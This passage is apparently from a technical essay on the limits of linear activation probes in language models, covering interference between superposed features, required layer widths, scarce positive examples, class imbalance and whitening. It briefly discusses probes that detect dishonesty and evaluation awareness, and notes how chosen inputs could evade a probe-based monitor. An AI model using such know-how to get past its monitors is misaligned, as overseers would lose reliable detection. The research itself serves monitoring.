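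Language models seem to behave similarly. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained probes on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. For each concept, they trained one probe on the raw activations, another on activations rescaled to length 1, and a third on the length alone. Rescaling made little difference to probe performance, and the length-only probes stayed near chance. Activation length varied considerably in some models, particularly Gemma, so a lack of variation doesn't fully explain the result. But probes usually read these familiar concepts well, and the experiment did not measure interference.

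Scale affects reconstruction error, so a lower error can make a change to a probe look more useful than it is. Shi and colleagues compare two linear readouts of *n* features that have equal variance and are spread as evenly as possible in *d* dimensions. The readout along each feature's own direction has *n*/*d* times the squared error of the best linear readout, which is a tenfold difference with 10,000 features and 1,000 dimensions. But in this arrangement, the best readout is the same probe vector divided by 10. It reduces the error by shrinking every score towards zero, and it ranks inputs in the same order.

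Recall at a given false-positive rate therefore depends on the target's strength relative to the other active features and on *k*/*d*. Doubling the relative strength has the same effect as quadrupling the layer's width or removing three quarters of the competing features. For a target of strength 0.3 to reach 80% recall at a 1% false-positive rate, the layer would need about 11,000 dimensions, or the number of other active features would have to fall to nine.

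### Reading every feature on every input

Garg and colleagues set a much stricter standard than how well one probe works on typical inputs. They consider a layer with *n* features, each with a value between −1 and 1, where any combination of up to *k* features may be active at once. A designer may choose every feature's direction and every probe vector, but every probe must read its own feature to within a fixed error *ε* for every such combination.

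For linear probes to read *k* active features out of *n*, a layer width proportional to *k*² log *n* is provably sufficient, and a width at least proportional to (*k*²/log *k*) log(*n*/*k*) is necessary. The required width therefore grows almost with the square of the number of active features. Classical results on recovering sparse signals show that a width proportional to *k* log(*n*/*k*) is enough for a nonlinear decoder. With ten times as many active features, linear probes need a layer nearly 100 times as wide, while one about ten times as wide is enough for a nonlinear decoder.

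The total number of features enters these formulas only through its logarithm. A layer can therefore store exponentially many features that linear probes can read, as long as few are active at once.

The sufficient width comes from a construction in which each feature has a random direction, its probe is the same vector, and the layer is wide enough to keep every overlap below *ε*/*k*. Then *k* overlaps can't shift a reading by more than *ε*, even if they all push it the same way. Random overlaps have a typical size of 1/√*d*, so keeping them below *ε*/*k* requires a width that grows with *k*²/*ε*².

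Garg and colleagues prove that no other design can do much better by using a table with *n* rows and *n* columns, where the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the response of probe *i* to feature *j*. Diagonal entries must be close to 1 because each probe has to read its own feature, and all other entries measure interference. The table is the product of an *n* × *d* matrix and a *d* × *n* matrix, so its rank (the number of independent rows) can't exceed *d*. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that a table with ones on the diagonal and very small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If *d* is too small, at least one entry off the diagonal must therefore be larger than *ε*/*k*.

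One large entry is not enough to make a probe fail, so the proof applies Alon's theorem to every sufficiently large group of features, which shows that each group contains an interfering pair. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, then implies that there are so many interfering pairs that some probe must respond too strongly to at least 2*k* other features. At least *k* of these responses have the same sign. An input that activates those *k* features together shifts the reading by more than *ε*, so the design fails.

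A probe vector need not match its feature's direction, so the proof can't simply show that some feature directions must overlap. Garg and colleagues construct a layer whose feature directions all nearly coincide, while each probe vector is almost perpendicular to the feature it reads. They start with nearly perpendicular directions, then add one large shared component to every feature direction and a different shared component to every probe vector. These two components barely affect the readings because they are almost perpendicular to each other. A probe can therefore work even at a large angle to its feature's direction. If all feature directions and probe vectors have length 1, such arrangements disappear as the permitted error shrinks.

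### Detection with a bias and an activation function

Detecting a feature can be easier than measuring its value, as with the antipodal pair. Garg and colleagues therefore prove a second version of their lower bound for features that are either present or absent. Each probe may have its own threshold but must classify every combination of up to *k* active features correctly. The necessary width is of the same order as in the first version. The antipodal pair does not meet this standard, because its probe misses the target whenever both features are present.

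Adding a bias and an activation function such as ReLU doesn't lower the bound. A bias only moves the threshold. An increasing activation function never reverses the order of two scores, so if it puts every positive above every negative, the original scores already did, and a linear probe with a suitable threshold would have classified the inputs equally well. To avoid the near-quadratic requirement, a decoder has to do more than apply one such function to one linear score. It might estimate several features together and correct the estimates repeatedly, as an autoencoder proposed by Vompa does.

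### A fixed set of active features

Vompa drops the requirement that a layer handle every combination of active features. He fixes one set of *k* active features, draws all the feature directions at random, and calculates the chance that every reading is accurate when each probe uses its feature's own direction.

The interference in one reading has a variance of at most *k*/*d*, and Vompa shows that the chance of it exceeding *ε* in either direction is at most 2exp(−*dε*²/2*k*). Adding this chance over all *n* features gives an upper limit on the chance that any reading fails. To keep the total below *δ* in the absence of noise, it is enough that

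*d* ≥ (2*k*/*ε*²) ln(2*n*/*δ*)

For a fixed error and failure rate, the sufficient width grows only with *k* log *n*, although the decoder is still linear.

Vompa also separates errors by whether the affected feature is active. An inactive feature should read zero, but it receives interference from all *k* active features, and enough interference can make it look present, which is a false positive. An active feature receives interference from the other *k* − 1, which causes a false negative if it lowers the reading too much. The amount of interference is almost the same in both cases, but there are usually far more inactive features. With 100 active features out of 10,000, about 99% of the calculated failure risk comes from false positives.

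One threshold separates the active features from the inactive ones if

largest error on an inactive feature < smallest active value − largest error on an active feature

When all errors are smaller than *ε*, this holds as long as the weakest active feature has a value greater than 2*ε*. A feature with a value of 1 allows errors of up to 0.5, while one with a value of 0.3 allows only 0.15. The sufficient width grows with 1/*ε*², so it is about 11 times as large when the weakest feature has a value of 0.3 instead of 1.

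Vompa checked the calculation in simulations with 2 to 24 active features, up to 4,096 total features and up to 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials per combination. A normal approximation matched the observed failure rate more closely as failures became rarer. The simulations used random directions, so they test the mathematics but not whether language models satisfy its assumptions. Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative.

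### Why the two results don't conflict

The difference between *k*² and *k* comes from the signs of the overlaps. In the worst case, all *k* overlaps push the reading in the same direction, so their total is *k* times one overlap. On a typical input, positive and negative overlaps largely cancel, and the total grows only as √*k*. Since an overlap is typically about 1/√*d*, keeping the total small requires a width *d* proportional to *k*² in the worst case and to *k* in the typical case.

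A researcher interested in one specific feature needs even less width, because only one reading has to be accurate. The following table compares sufficient widths when 100 of 10 million features are active, the permitted error is 0.5 and the chance of failure is 1%. The first row uses the random construction of Garg and colleagues, where the 1% is the chance that the construction itself fails.

| What must be accurate | Sufficient width |
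|---|---|
| Every feature, for every combination of 100 active features | about 2.9 million |
| Every feature, for one fixed set of 100 active features | about 17,000 |
| One named feature, for one fixed set of 100 active features | about 4,200 |

This example uses 10 million features, far more than the earlier ones, because the worst-case construction is pointless for a smaller number. With 10,000 features, a designer could give each one its own dimension. Smaller widths than these would also work. For example, a direct calculation with the normal distribution reduces the last one to about 2,700.

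In the running example, suppose that 10,000 features share the 1,000 dimensions and that every active feature has strength 1. On a typical input, the highest reading among the 9,900 inactive features is about 1.2 and the lowest among the 100 active ones is about 0.2, so no threshold can separate the two groups. Yet across many inputs, a probe for any one of these features has an AUC of about 0.99. A layer can therefore be far too narrow to meet the standard of Garg and colleagues while a particular probe works well, so the theorem alone is not enough to explain why a particular probe failed.

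Vompa's result is closer to what a researcher needs, but it assumes a fixed set of active features and random directions, whereas a trained network has fixed directions and encounters many sets of features. If each set fails for at most 1% of random layers, then a random layer fails, on average, on at most 1% of the sets. This bound may not hold for a trained network, because training doesn't draw directions at random. In the toy models, it favoured familiar combinations of features over unfamiliar ones.

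The worst case matters when someone can choose the input to evade a monitor. In the same layer of 10,000 features, the 100 that overlap the target most negatively would together lower its reading by about 8.4, compared with a typical disturbance of 0.316. The ten most negative alone would cancel a target of strength 1. Natural text may not be able to activate such a combination, since features such as "written in French" and "written in German" rarely occur together.

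## How many positive examples a probe needs to find a weak feature

In the running example, a probe that uses the target feature's true direction gets an AUC of 0.75. A probe that has to learn the direction from labelled examples does worse, because interference affects the estimate of the direction as well as the probe's readings. With few positive examples, the error in the direction can lower the AUC more than the interference in the readings does.

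### Deriving the accuracy of the learned direction

The simplest way to train a linear probe is to subtract the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive examples and use the result as the probe vector. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) uses such probes to detect whether a model represents its input as a test or as real use.

Each positive activation is *aw*ₜ plus an interference vector with a squared length of about *k*, and each negative is interference only. If *n* interference vectors are independent, their random parts largely cancel in the average, which leaves an error with a squared length of about *k*/*n*. Anything that both classes have in common disappears in the subtraction. The probe vector is therefore

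*v* = *aw*ₜ + *e*, where *e* has a squared length of about *k*(1/*n*₊ + 1/*n*₋)

Here *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. If interference is equally strong in all directions, only about one part in *d* of the squared error lies along *w*ₜ, so *e* is almost perpendicular to the target. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of *v* is *a*² plus the squared length of *e*, and the cosine of the angle between the probe vector and the true direction is

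cosine = *a* / √(*a*² + *k*(1/*n*₊ + 1/*n*₋))

When the probe vector is rescaled to length 1, the target raises the probe's reading by *a* times the cosine. Interference is equally large in every direction, so its standard deviation in the reading is still √(*k*/*d*). The separation between positives and negatives is therefore the cosine times 0.95, the separation for a known direction. The AUC and the recall follow from the earlier formulas.

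With 1,000 labels, half of them positive, the squared error is 100 × (1/500 + 1/500) = 0.4, more than four times the squared signal of 0.09. The cosine is 0.3/√0.49 = 0.43 and the AUC is 0.61. With 10 positives among the 1,000 labels, the squared error is 10.1, the cosine is 0.09 and the AUC is 0.53.

| Positives | Negatives | Cosine | AUC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
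| 10 | 990 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 900 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 1.9% |
| 500 | 500 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 2.7% |
| 1,100 | 100,000 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| Direction known | | 1 | 0.75 | 8.4% |

These are typical values. The cosine varies by about 0.03 between training sets, which is a third of the value in the first row but small compared with the values in the lower rows.

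*High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* (Fan and Fan, 2008) derives an equivalent formula for a classifier that compares an input with two estimated class means. It proves that errors in the estimated means can accumulate over many dimensions until the classifier does no better than guessing, even when the true means would separate the classes perfectly. The paper's remedy is to use only the few coordinates in which the classes differ most. This doesn't work directly on activations, because a feature's direction usually runs across many coordinates, but it is one reason to try probing in the basis of a sparse autoencoder.

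### Why more negatives don't help much

The formula is symmetric in positives and negatives, so with a fixed number of labels an even split is best. In practice, negatives are often very easy to collect and positives are scarce. Unlimited negatives remove the term 1/*n*₋ but leave 1/*n*₊, which is why the first two rows of the table are practically the same.

For the cosine to reach about 0.7, the squared error must be no larger than the squared signal. Even with unlimited negatives, this requires

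*n*₊ ≈ *k*/*a*²

The running example needs about 1,100 positives, or about 2,200 if there are only as many negatives as positives. A target of strength 1 would need 100 positives, and one of strength 0.1 would need 10,000.

The number of dimensions doesn't appear in this requirement. A wider layer spreads the estimation error over more dimensions, but its total length stays the same. It does reduce the interference in the final reading, so the AUC still improves. When positives are few and negatives plentiful, the separation that the trained probe achieves is approximately

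*S*√(*n*₊/*d*), with *S* = *a*²*d*/*k*

*S* is the squared separation for a known direction. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) uses the same scaling, in which *S* must grow in proportion to √*d* for the error rate to stay between chance and zero when the training set is fixed. Halving a target's strength divides *S* by four, so under this scaling, keeping the same AUC takes 16 times as many positives.

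The number of positives also limits the accuracy of logistic regression, which fits *v* and *b* so that the score predicts the log-odds of a positive. Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proved this for a fixed number of dimensions. In his simulation with a single input variable, the dataset grew from 1,000 to 1,000,000 examples, but the average number of positives grew only from 20 to 160. The squared error of the estimated slope fell about ninefold, in line with the eightfold increase in positives. Huang, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?*, found that the number of positives also limits tests of whether a rare label is related to the data, including in high dimensions.

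The derivation assumes that the positive examples are independent. A hundred tokens from one deceptive transcript are therefore worth fewer than a hundred positives, because many of the same background features are active in all of them and don't average out. A researcher with ten transcripts may be closer to the first row of the table than she would expect from her token count.

### Class weights, resampling and thresholds

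Class imbalance causes a second problem, which is easier to fix. A difference-of-means probe needs a threshold, and the obvious one, halfway between the two classes' average scores in the training data, fails badly with 10 positives and 990 negatives.

The probe classifies its training data perfectly but misses essentially every new positive, because the probe vector contains the interference of the ten positives it was trained on. When it scores those same positives, this interference is multiplied by itself and adds about 10 to their average. New positives don't get this increase, so they average 0.09, compared with 0 for new negatives, and both groups have a standard deviation of about 1. The halfway threshold is about 5, so almost no new input reaches it.

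Lowering the threshold to 2.3 restores the 1% false-positive rate, but recall is then only 1.3%. Moving the threshold trades misses against false alarms but leaves the AUC at 0.53.

Class weighting makes each positive example count for more during training, and oversampling repeats the positive examples. Neither can improve the direction of a difference-of-means probe, because repeating each of ten activations 99 times leaves their average, and the interference in it, unchanged.

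A similar result holds for support vector machines, which choose the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes. One correction makes the margin wider on the side of the rare class. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) proves that if a linear boundary can separate the training data perfectly, this correction shifts the constant *b* but leaves the vector *v* unchanged.

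The shift can still be worth a lot. Lyu and colleagues considered what happens as the number of dimensions grows, with *S* also growing and far more examples than dimensions. Ignoring constant factors, there are three cases:

- If *S* × *n*₊ is much larger than *d*, the classifier detects nearly all positives without correction.
- If *S* × *n*₊ is much smaller than *d* but *S*² × *n*₊ is much larger, the uncorrected classifier misses nearly all positives, while the corrected one detects nearly all of them.
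- If *S*² × *n*₊ is much smaller than *d*, the average of the two classes' error rates stays near 50% whatever the correction.

In the middle case, the direction was good enough and only the threshold was wrong. The running example has an *S* of only 0.9, so these limits don't apply to it exactly. With 10 positives, though, it resembles the last case, because *S*² × *n*₊ is about 8 and *d* is 1,000.

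Wang showed that duplicating positives at random increases the variance of the estimated coefficients by up to 25%, because some positives end up counting more than others. Discarding negatives loses little precision as long as many more negatives than positives remain. In a simulation with 100,000 examples, about 0.4% of them positive, cutting the negatives to roughly the number of positives lost considerable precision, but keeping more than a tenth of the negatives worked almost as well as keeping them all.

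If a probe's AUC is high but its recall at the default threshold is near zero, the threshold is wrong, and a few labelled examples may be enough to reset it. If recall is near zero and the AUC is near 0.5, changing the threshold won't help. The researcher then needs more positive examples or a different method, unless the concept is absent from the activations.

### Why accuracy hides the miss

If 1% of a test set is positive, a probe that never flags anything is 99% accurate. In the running example, the probe with the halfway threshold gets this score, so a researcher who looks only at accuracy might conclude that it works.

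This outcome is typical of training on imbalanced, high-dimensional data. According to *New Hard-thresholding Rules based on Data Splitting in High-dimensional Imbalanced Classification* (2021), the error rate on the common class can tend to 0 while the error rate on the rare class tends to 1. When this happens, the probe's overall accuracy improves even as it misses more of the rare class. The effect requires both imbalance and high dimension. With a fixed number of dimensions, standard linear discriminant analysis approaches the best possible error rate for both classes as the data grow.

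Training accuracy is even less informative. In *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, Candès and Sur (2018) calculated when a linear boundary can perfectly separate examples whose labels are unrelated to the data. With balanced classes, this is almost certain when there are fewer than two examples per dimension. The limit rises to about four examples per dimension when 90% of the labels are the same, and their formula gives roughly 19 when only 1% are positive. In the running example's 1,000 dimensions, a probe could therefore perfectly fit about 19,000 randomly labelled examples, including 190 positives.

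### How logistic regression differs

Most researchers train probes with logistic regression instead of a difference of means, but the two are closely related when there are enough negatives. *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance* (2021) shows that if the negatives follow a normal distribution and their number grows without limit, the logistic regression vector depends on the positives only through their average. The vector also depends on how much the negatives vary in each direction, which matters when a few directions account for most of the variation. If interference is equal in all directions, logistic regression gives the difference-of-means direction and needs the same number of positives.

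The two methods give different results when there are too few examples for the number of dimensions. If a boundary separates the training data perfectly, logistic regression without a penalty on large coefficients has no finite solution, because increasing the coefficients always improves the fit. Lyu and colleagues explain that the direction of *v* still converges during training to that of the support vector machine.

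The direction found by logistic regression can be worse than the difference of means, because logistic regression has more freedom to fit the interference in individual examples. For the running example with 500 positives and 500 negatives, solving the equations of Lyu and colleagues gives logistic regression a cosine of about 0.30 and an AUC of 0.58. The difference of means has a cosine of 0.43 and an AUC of 0.61. With 10 positives and 990 negatives, both methods have a cosine of about 0.09, although the equations are less reliable for so few positives.

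A penalty on large coefficients reduces this overfitting. As the penalty gets stronger, *v* shrinks and its direction approaches the difference of means. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) discusses an earlier finding that an infinitely strong penalty gives the lowest test error for two normally distributed classes of equal size. For classes of unequal size, the best penalty is finite, but test error also depends on the threshold. A low score in the running example is therefore not a sign that the difference of means is too crude, because a more flexible probe would be fitted to the same few positives and could fit their interference in more ways.

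Overfitting affects the rare class more than the common one. Lyu and colleagues simulated 10,000 examples with 4,000 dimensions and 15% positives. Training moved the scores of more than half the positives to the edge of the margin, where they looked safely classified. It did not shift the scores of new positives this way, and these were often misclassified. The researchers saw the same pattern in activations from BERT, an early language model, for 6,377 film reviews, 2% of which belonged to the rare class.

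An older rule of thumb in statistics calls for 10 to 20 positives per variable in a logistic regression, or 10,000 to 20,000 positives for 1,000 dimensions. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) discusses the rule in connection with rare-events bias, which makes predicted probabilities too low on average, and notes research showing that total sample size and the share of positives also matter. The rule is a poor guide to whether a probe can find a feature because it doesn't account for the feature's strength. In the running example, a target of strength 3.2 needs only about 10 positives for a cosine of 0.7.

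### Measurements on language models

Published experiments with very few positives are more encouraging than the running example. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained several kinds of probe to detect spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9B and to detect dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B. They compared training on balanced sets with training on the same positives plus 1,750 negatives for spam or 340 for dishonesty.

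With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised the AUC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains fell to 0.000 and 0.007. The formula predicts this pattern for a strong feature. Adding unlimited negatives has the same effect as doubling a balanced training set, which helps until the direction is good enough. For a target of strength 2 in the running example, adding 1,750 negatives raises the AUC from 0.73 to 0.81 with one positive and from 0.97 to 0.99 with ten. With 100 positives, the added negatives make almost no difference. The measured gains match the formula only qualitatively, since the best probes included other types and nobody has measured *a* or *k* for these tasks.

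The results also improved when the researchers had GPT-4o mini write additional spam emails based on the real ones. For the five best probes, doubling the positives this way raised the AUC by 0.026 and recall at a 1% false-positive rate by about 10 percentage points, roughly as much as doubling the real examples. Synthetic positives can add information that duplicates can't, because a new email activates different background features, which helps average out the interference. But the generated emails also share a style, which doesn't average out. Using them to increase the positives tenfold or twentyfold made the probes worse, especially when the researchers started with very few real emails.

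Probes generally learned to detect spam from few positive examples more easily in larger Qwen3 models, though not every increase in size helped. Wider layers would have this effect in the running example, but larger models may also represent spam more strongly.

These results don't show that ten positives are enough for a weak feature. Tyagi and Heimersheim call spam a relatively simple concept for modern models, and they kept only examples that the model could already classify correctly or, in the dishonesty task, questions to which it knew the answer. Spam also differs from ordinary email in many ways, such as topic, tone and formatting. A difference-of-means probe adds up all these differences, so the effective strength is that of the whole group of features rather than "spam" alone. Some of these differences may not carry over to other data. On text messages, the extra negatives raised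 the email probes' AUC by only 0.012 with 1 to 10 positives and lowered recall by 3 percentage points.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested milder class imbalances, with at least 5% positives. It also varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 on 113 datasets. None of these experiments varied a feature's strength while holding the number of positives fixed, so the relationship *n*₊ ≈ *k*/*a*² remains a prediction for language models.

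## Dominant directions and probes that correct for them

So far, interference in the running example has been equally strong in every direction. Language-model activations usually vary much less evenly. *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu, 2024) scored how evenly sentence representations vary across directions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and LLaMA 2 scored close to 0. A probe that overlaps a dominant direction even slightly picks up a lot of variation unrelated to its target. This interference is easier to correct than interference from many small overlaps, because a researcher can measure it without labels.

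### One dominant direction in the running example

Add a direction *u* of length 1 along which activations vary with a standard deviation of 10, whether or not the target is present. The variance is then 100 along *u* and 0.1 along every direction perpendicular to it, so *u* accounts for half of the total. Suppose the cosine between *u* and the target direction is 0.1, about three times the typical overlap of two random directions in 1,000 dimensions. The target direction can be split into two parts:

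*w*ₜ = 0.1*u* + 0.995*r*, where *r* has length 1 and is perpendicular to *u*

A probe that uses *w*ₜ itself has a reading with variance

0.1² × 100 + 0.995² × 0.1 = 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.1

The dominant direction contributes ten times as much variance as the 100 active features together. It lowers the separation between positives and negatives from 0.95 to 0.3/√1.1 = 0.29, the AUC from 0.75 to 0.58, and recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 8% to 2%.

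A different probe vector can avoid most of this. Let *C* be the covariance matrix of the activations, a table that records how every pair of coordinates varies together. The variance of a probe's reading is *v*ᵀ*Cv*, so

separation = *a*(*v*·*w*ₜ) / √(*v*ᵀ*Cv*)

This is largest when *v* = *C*⁻¹*w*ₜ, where it equals *a*√(*w*ₜᵀ*C*⁻¹*w*ₜ). In the example, multiplying by *C*⁻¹ divides each part of *w*ₜ by the variance along it:

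*C*⁻¹*w*ₜ = (0.1/100)*u* + (0.995/0.1)*r* = 0.001*u* + 9.95*r*

separation = 0.3 × √(0.01/100 + 0.99/0.1) = 0.3 × √9.9 = 0.94

The AUC returns to about 0.75 and the recall to about 8%. The corrected probe's score barely depends on the component along *u*, so the probe loses only the 1% of the target's squared length that lies in that direction.

The correction can't raise the AUC above 0.75, because the other 100 active features still interfere equally in all remaining directions. It also helps less when the target lies mostly along the dominant direction. If the cosine between the two were 0.9 instead of 0.1, the simple readout would have an AUC of 0.51 and the corrected one only 0.62.

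Dominant directions hurt a probe more when it learns its direction from examples. With 100 positives and plentiful negatives, the average of the positives has a random error of about 10/√100 = 1 along *u*, while the target's own component along *u* is only 0.03. The difference of means therefore points largely along *u*, and its AUC is about 0.51, compared with 0.58 without a dominant direction. Reducing the error to the size of the target's component would take about 110,000 positives. If the researcher knows the covariance *C* and multiplies the difference of means by *C*⁻¹, the AUC returns to 0.58 with the same 100 positives.

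### Linear discriminant analysis

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) uses a probe of the form *C*⁻¹(mean of positives − mean of negatives). *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that LDA finds the direction that maximises the variance between the two classes relative to the variance within them. If activations vary equally in all directions, LDA gives the same direction as the difference of means.

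If positives and negatives follow normal distributions with the same covariance, no score has a higher AUC than LDA's, according to *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026). Under the same assumptions, logistic regression with unlimited data finds the LDA direction without computing a covariance. Dominant directions are thus a problem of limited data, and of the inductive biases that favor one probe over another when the data are not enough to settle the choice.

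### Why ordinary training neglects weak directions

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show where these preferences come from. Researchers usually train logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which adds the squared length of the probe vector, multiplied by a constant *τ*, to the training loss. The penalty treats all directions alike in the raw coordinates. Its effect becomes clearer in whitened coordinates, where the activations have a variance of 1 in every direction. Let *λ*ⱼ be the original variance along direction *j*, and *β*ⱼ the probe's coefficient on the whitened coordinate. The raw coefficient is *β*ⱼ/√*λ*ⱼ, so the penalty equals

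*τ* Σ *β*ⱼ²/*λ*ⱼ, summed over all directions

The penalty divides each squared coefficient by the variance of its direction. For the probe's score to change by 1 per standard deviation along the dominant direction in the example, the probe needs a raw coefficient of 0.1, which adds 0.01*τ* to the penalty. For the same change along any other direction, it needs a raw coefficient of 3.16, which adds 10*τ*, a thousand times as much. A probe with few labels therefore tends to use any chance difference between the classes along the dominant direction.

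This preference remains even when the penalty is very weak. With few examples in 1,000 dimensions, logistic regression then approaches the direction of the maximum-margin classifier, the support vector machine of the previous section. This classifier uses the shortest probe vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Written in whitened coordinates, the squared length of that vector is the same sum, Σ *β*ⱼ²/*λ*ⱼ. If two directions separate the training examples by the same number of standard deviations, the classifier relies more on the one with the larger variance.

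Stopping training early has a similar effect. *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* (Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) analyses a linear model trained by gradient descent on squared error. After time *t*, the coefficient along direction *j* has covered a share 1 − exp(−*λ*ⱼ*t*) of the distance to its final value. In the running example, the dominant coefficient has essentially reached its final value when the others have covered 1% of the distance to theirs.

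Some researchers reduce activations to their leading principal components, the directions with the most variance, before they train a probe. This sets every coefficient outside those components to zero. Keeping 100 of the example's 1,000 components retains 55% of the variance but only about 11% of the target's squared length, and the best linear probe on those 100 components has an AUC of 0.58. The target also adds too little variance to bring its own direction into the leading components. If 1% of inputs contain it, it raises the variance along its direction by less than 1%.

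Standardising, which rescales each coordinate to a variance of 1, often isn't enough. If *u* is spread evenly across all 1,000 coordinates, each one has a variance of 0.2. Standardising multiplies them all by the same number, so the dominant direction stays as dominant as before. Whitening also removes the correlations between coordinates, after which the penalty is *τ* Σ *β*ⱼ².

Every linear probe on whitened activations corresponds to one on the raw activations, so whitening adds no information and can only change which probe training produces. Wadia and colleagues point out that if a linear least-squares model has more examples than dimensions and is trained to its optimum, its predictions are the same with and without whitening.

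### Building an interference-aware probe

The covariance describes the background variation, so estimating it doesn't require any positives. A researcher with few labels can build a probe as follows:

1. Collect unlabelled activations from the same layer and from the kind of text that the probe will monitor, preferably many more than there are dimensions.
2. Subtract their mean and compute the covariance matrix *C*.
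3. Shrink it towards equal variance in all directions: *C*ᵧ = (1 − *γ*)*C* + *γmI*. Here *m* is the average variance per dimension, *I* is the identity matrix and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1.
4. Whiten the labelled activations by subtracting the same mean and multiplying by *C*ᵧ^(−1/2).
5. Fit a difference of means or a penalised logistic regression to the whitened examples.
6. Set the threshold on negatives that played no part in the training.

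If step 5 uses a difference of means, the result is LDA with a shrunken covariance. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) applies the formula in step 3 to language-model representations. The Ledoit–Wolf method, a common way to choose *γ*, calculates it from the data. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) applies this method to averaged activations to distinguish human-written from machine-written text, and sets the threshold to meet a target false-positive rate.

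Researchers often estimate the covariance from the labelled examples alone. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) subtracts each class's mean from its examples, pools the residuals and shrinks the covariance estimated from them. It avoids shrinking each class's covariance separately because doing so fails with two examples per class.

Theory gives a reason to estimate the covariance from additional data. *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (Amari, Ba and colleagues, 2020) studied linear regression with more dimensions than training examples. Correcting the training steps with a covariance estimated from those same examples led to the same final solution as ordinary gradient descent. Using the true covariance led to a different solution, which was better if the labels were noisy or if the signal lay in directions with little variance. In experiments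 with small image networks, the paper estimated the corresponding matrix from up to 100,000 unlabelled images. With fewer images, the results moved closer to those of ordinary gradient descent. The regression result may not apply exactly to probes, which are classifiers.

### Unlabelled positives

The unlabelled activations will contain some unrecognised positives. One might worry that whitening then suppresses the target along with the background. Let *C* be the covariance without the target and *p* the share of positives. The unlabelled data have the covariance

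*C* + *cw*ₜ*w*ₜᵀ, with *c* = *p*(1 − *p*)*a*²

The extra term does reduce the weight on the target, but by a standard identity for inverse matrices,

(*C* + *cw*ₜ*w*ₜᵀ)⁻¹*w*ₜ = *C*⁻¹*w*ₜ / (1 + *cw*ₜᵀ*C*⁻¹*w*ₜ)

The right-hand side is *C*⁻¹*w*ₜ divided by a number. This division shortens the probe vector but leaves its direction, and therefore its AUC, the same for any share of positives.

This result is exact if the researcher knows the target's direction. A learned difference of means also contains random error. The division reduces the target but not most of this error, so the target becomes weaker relative to the error. In the running example, it weakens by less than 1% when 1% of the unlabelled inputs are positive, and by about 18% when half are. The result also assumes that the target is the only difference between the classes and that shrinkage is negligible.

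### Why the covariance needs shrinkage

Correcting with an estimated covariance can do as much harm as not correcting at all. With 2,000 activations in 1,000 dimensions, random matrix theory predicts that the estimated variances of the example's ordinary directions will range from about 0.009 to 0.29, although each true variance is 0.1. Inverting the matrix gives the most weight to the directions that happened to vary least in the sample. On new inputs, these directions vary as much as the other ordinary directions, so the probe amplifies noise. *Linear Dimensionality Reduction for Word Embeddings in Tabular Data Classification* (2025) reports the same instability for word representations with only 300 dimensions. If there are fewer activations than dimensions, some estimated variances are zero and the inverse doesn't exist.

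The table shows the expected AUC in the running example when the researcher knows the target's direction but has to estimate the covariance.

| Covariance used in the probe | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.58 |
| From 1,100 activations, unshrunk | 0.58 |
| From 2,000 activations, unshrunk | 0.68 |
| From 10,000 activations, unshrunk | 0.74 |
| From 1,100 activations, *γ* = 0.5 | 0.74 |
| True covariance | 0.75 |

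With 1,100 activations, the noise from inverting the matrix cancels all the benefit of the correction. Shrinking the same estimate halfway restores nearly all of that benefit, because it makes the estimated variances of the ordinary directions much more similar while leaving the dominant direction's variance several hundred times larger. With this much shrinkage, even 200 activations would give an AUC of about 0.74. However, the example is unusually easy because it has a single dominant direction and equal variance in all the others. A layer with hundreds of unequal directions would need more data.

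An L2 penalty can partly replace shrinkage of the covariance estimate. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* notes that adding a constant to every variance before inverting the covariance is equivalent to shrinkage, up to an overall factor. Holstege and colleagues use a more flexible method by Ledoit and Wolf, which keeps the estimated directions and adjusts the variance along each one separately.

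### What whitening did in experiments

Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on spurious correlations, where a property matches the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Their synthetic dataset had 1,000 training examples. One "core" coordinate followed the label, one "spurious" coordinate matched it in 90% of cases and was five times as large, and the rest were noise. In the test data, the spurious coordinate matched the label only half the time.

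Without whitening, logistic regression relied on the spurious coordinate and used the noise to fit the roughly 10% of training examples where that coordinate was wrong. Its test accuracy fell as the number of noise coordinates grew. With whitening, accuracy was nearly perfect when there were fewer noise coordinates than examples, and still far higher than without whitening when there were more. The researchers also proved a formula for the coefficients of a maximum-margin classifier on whitened data as the number of examples grows and the ratio of noise coordinates to examples stays fixed above 1. For the settings of their simulation, the formula gives a coefficient of about 0.97 for the core coordinate and 0.004 for the spurious one.

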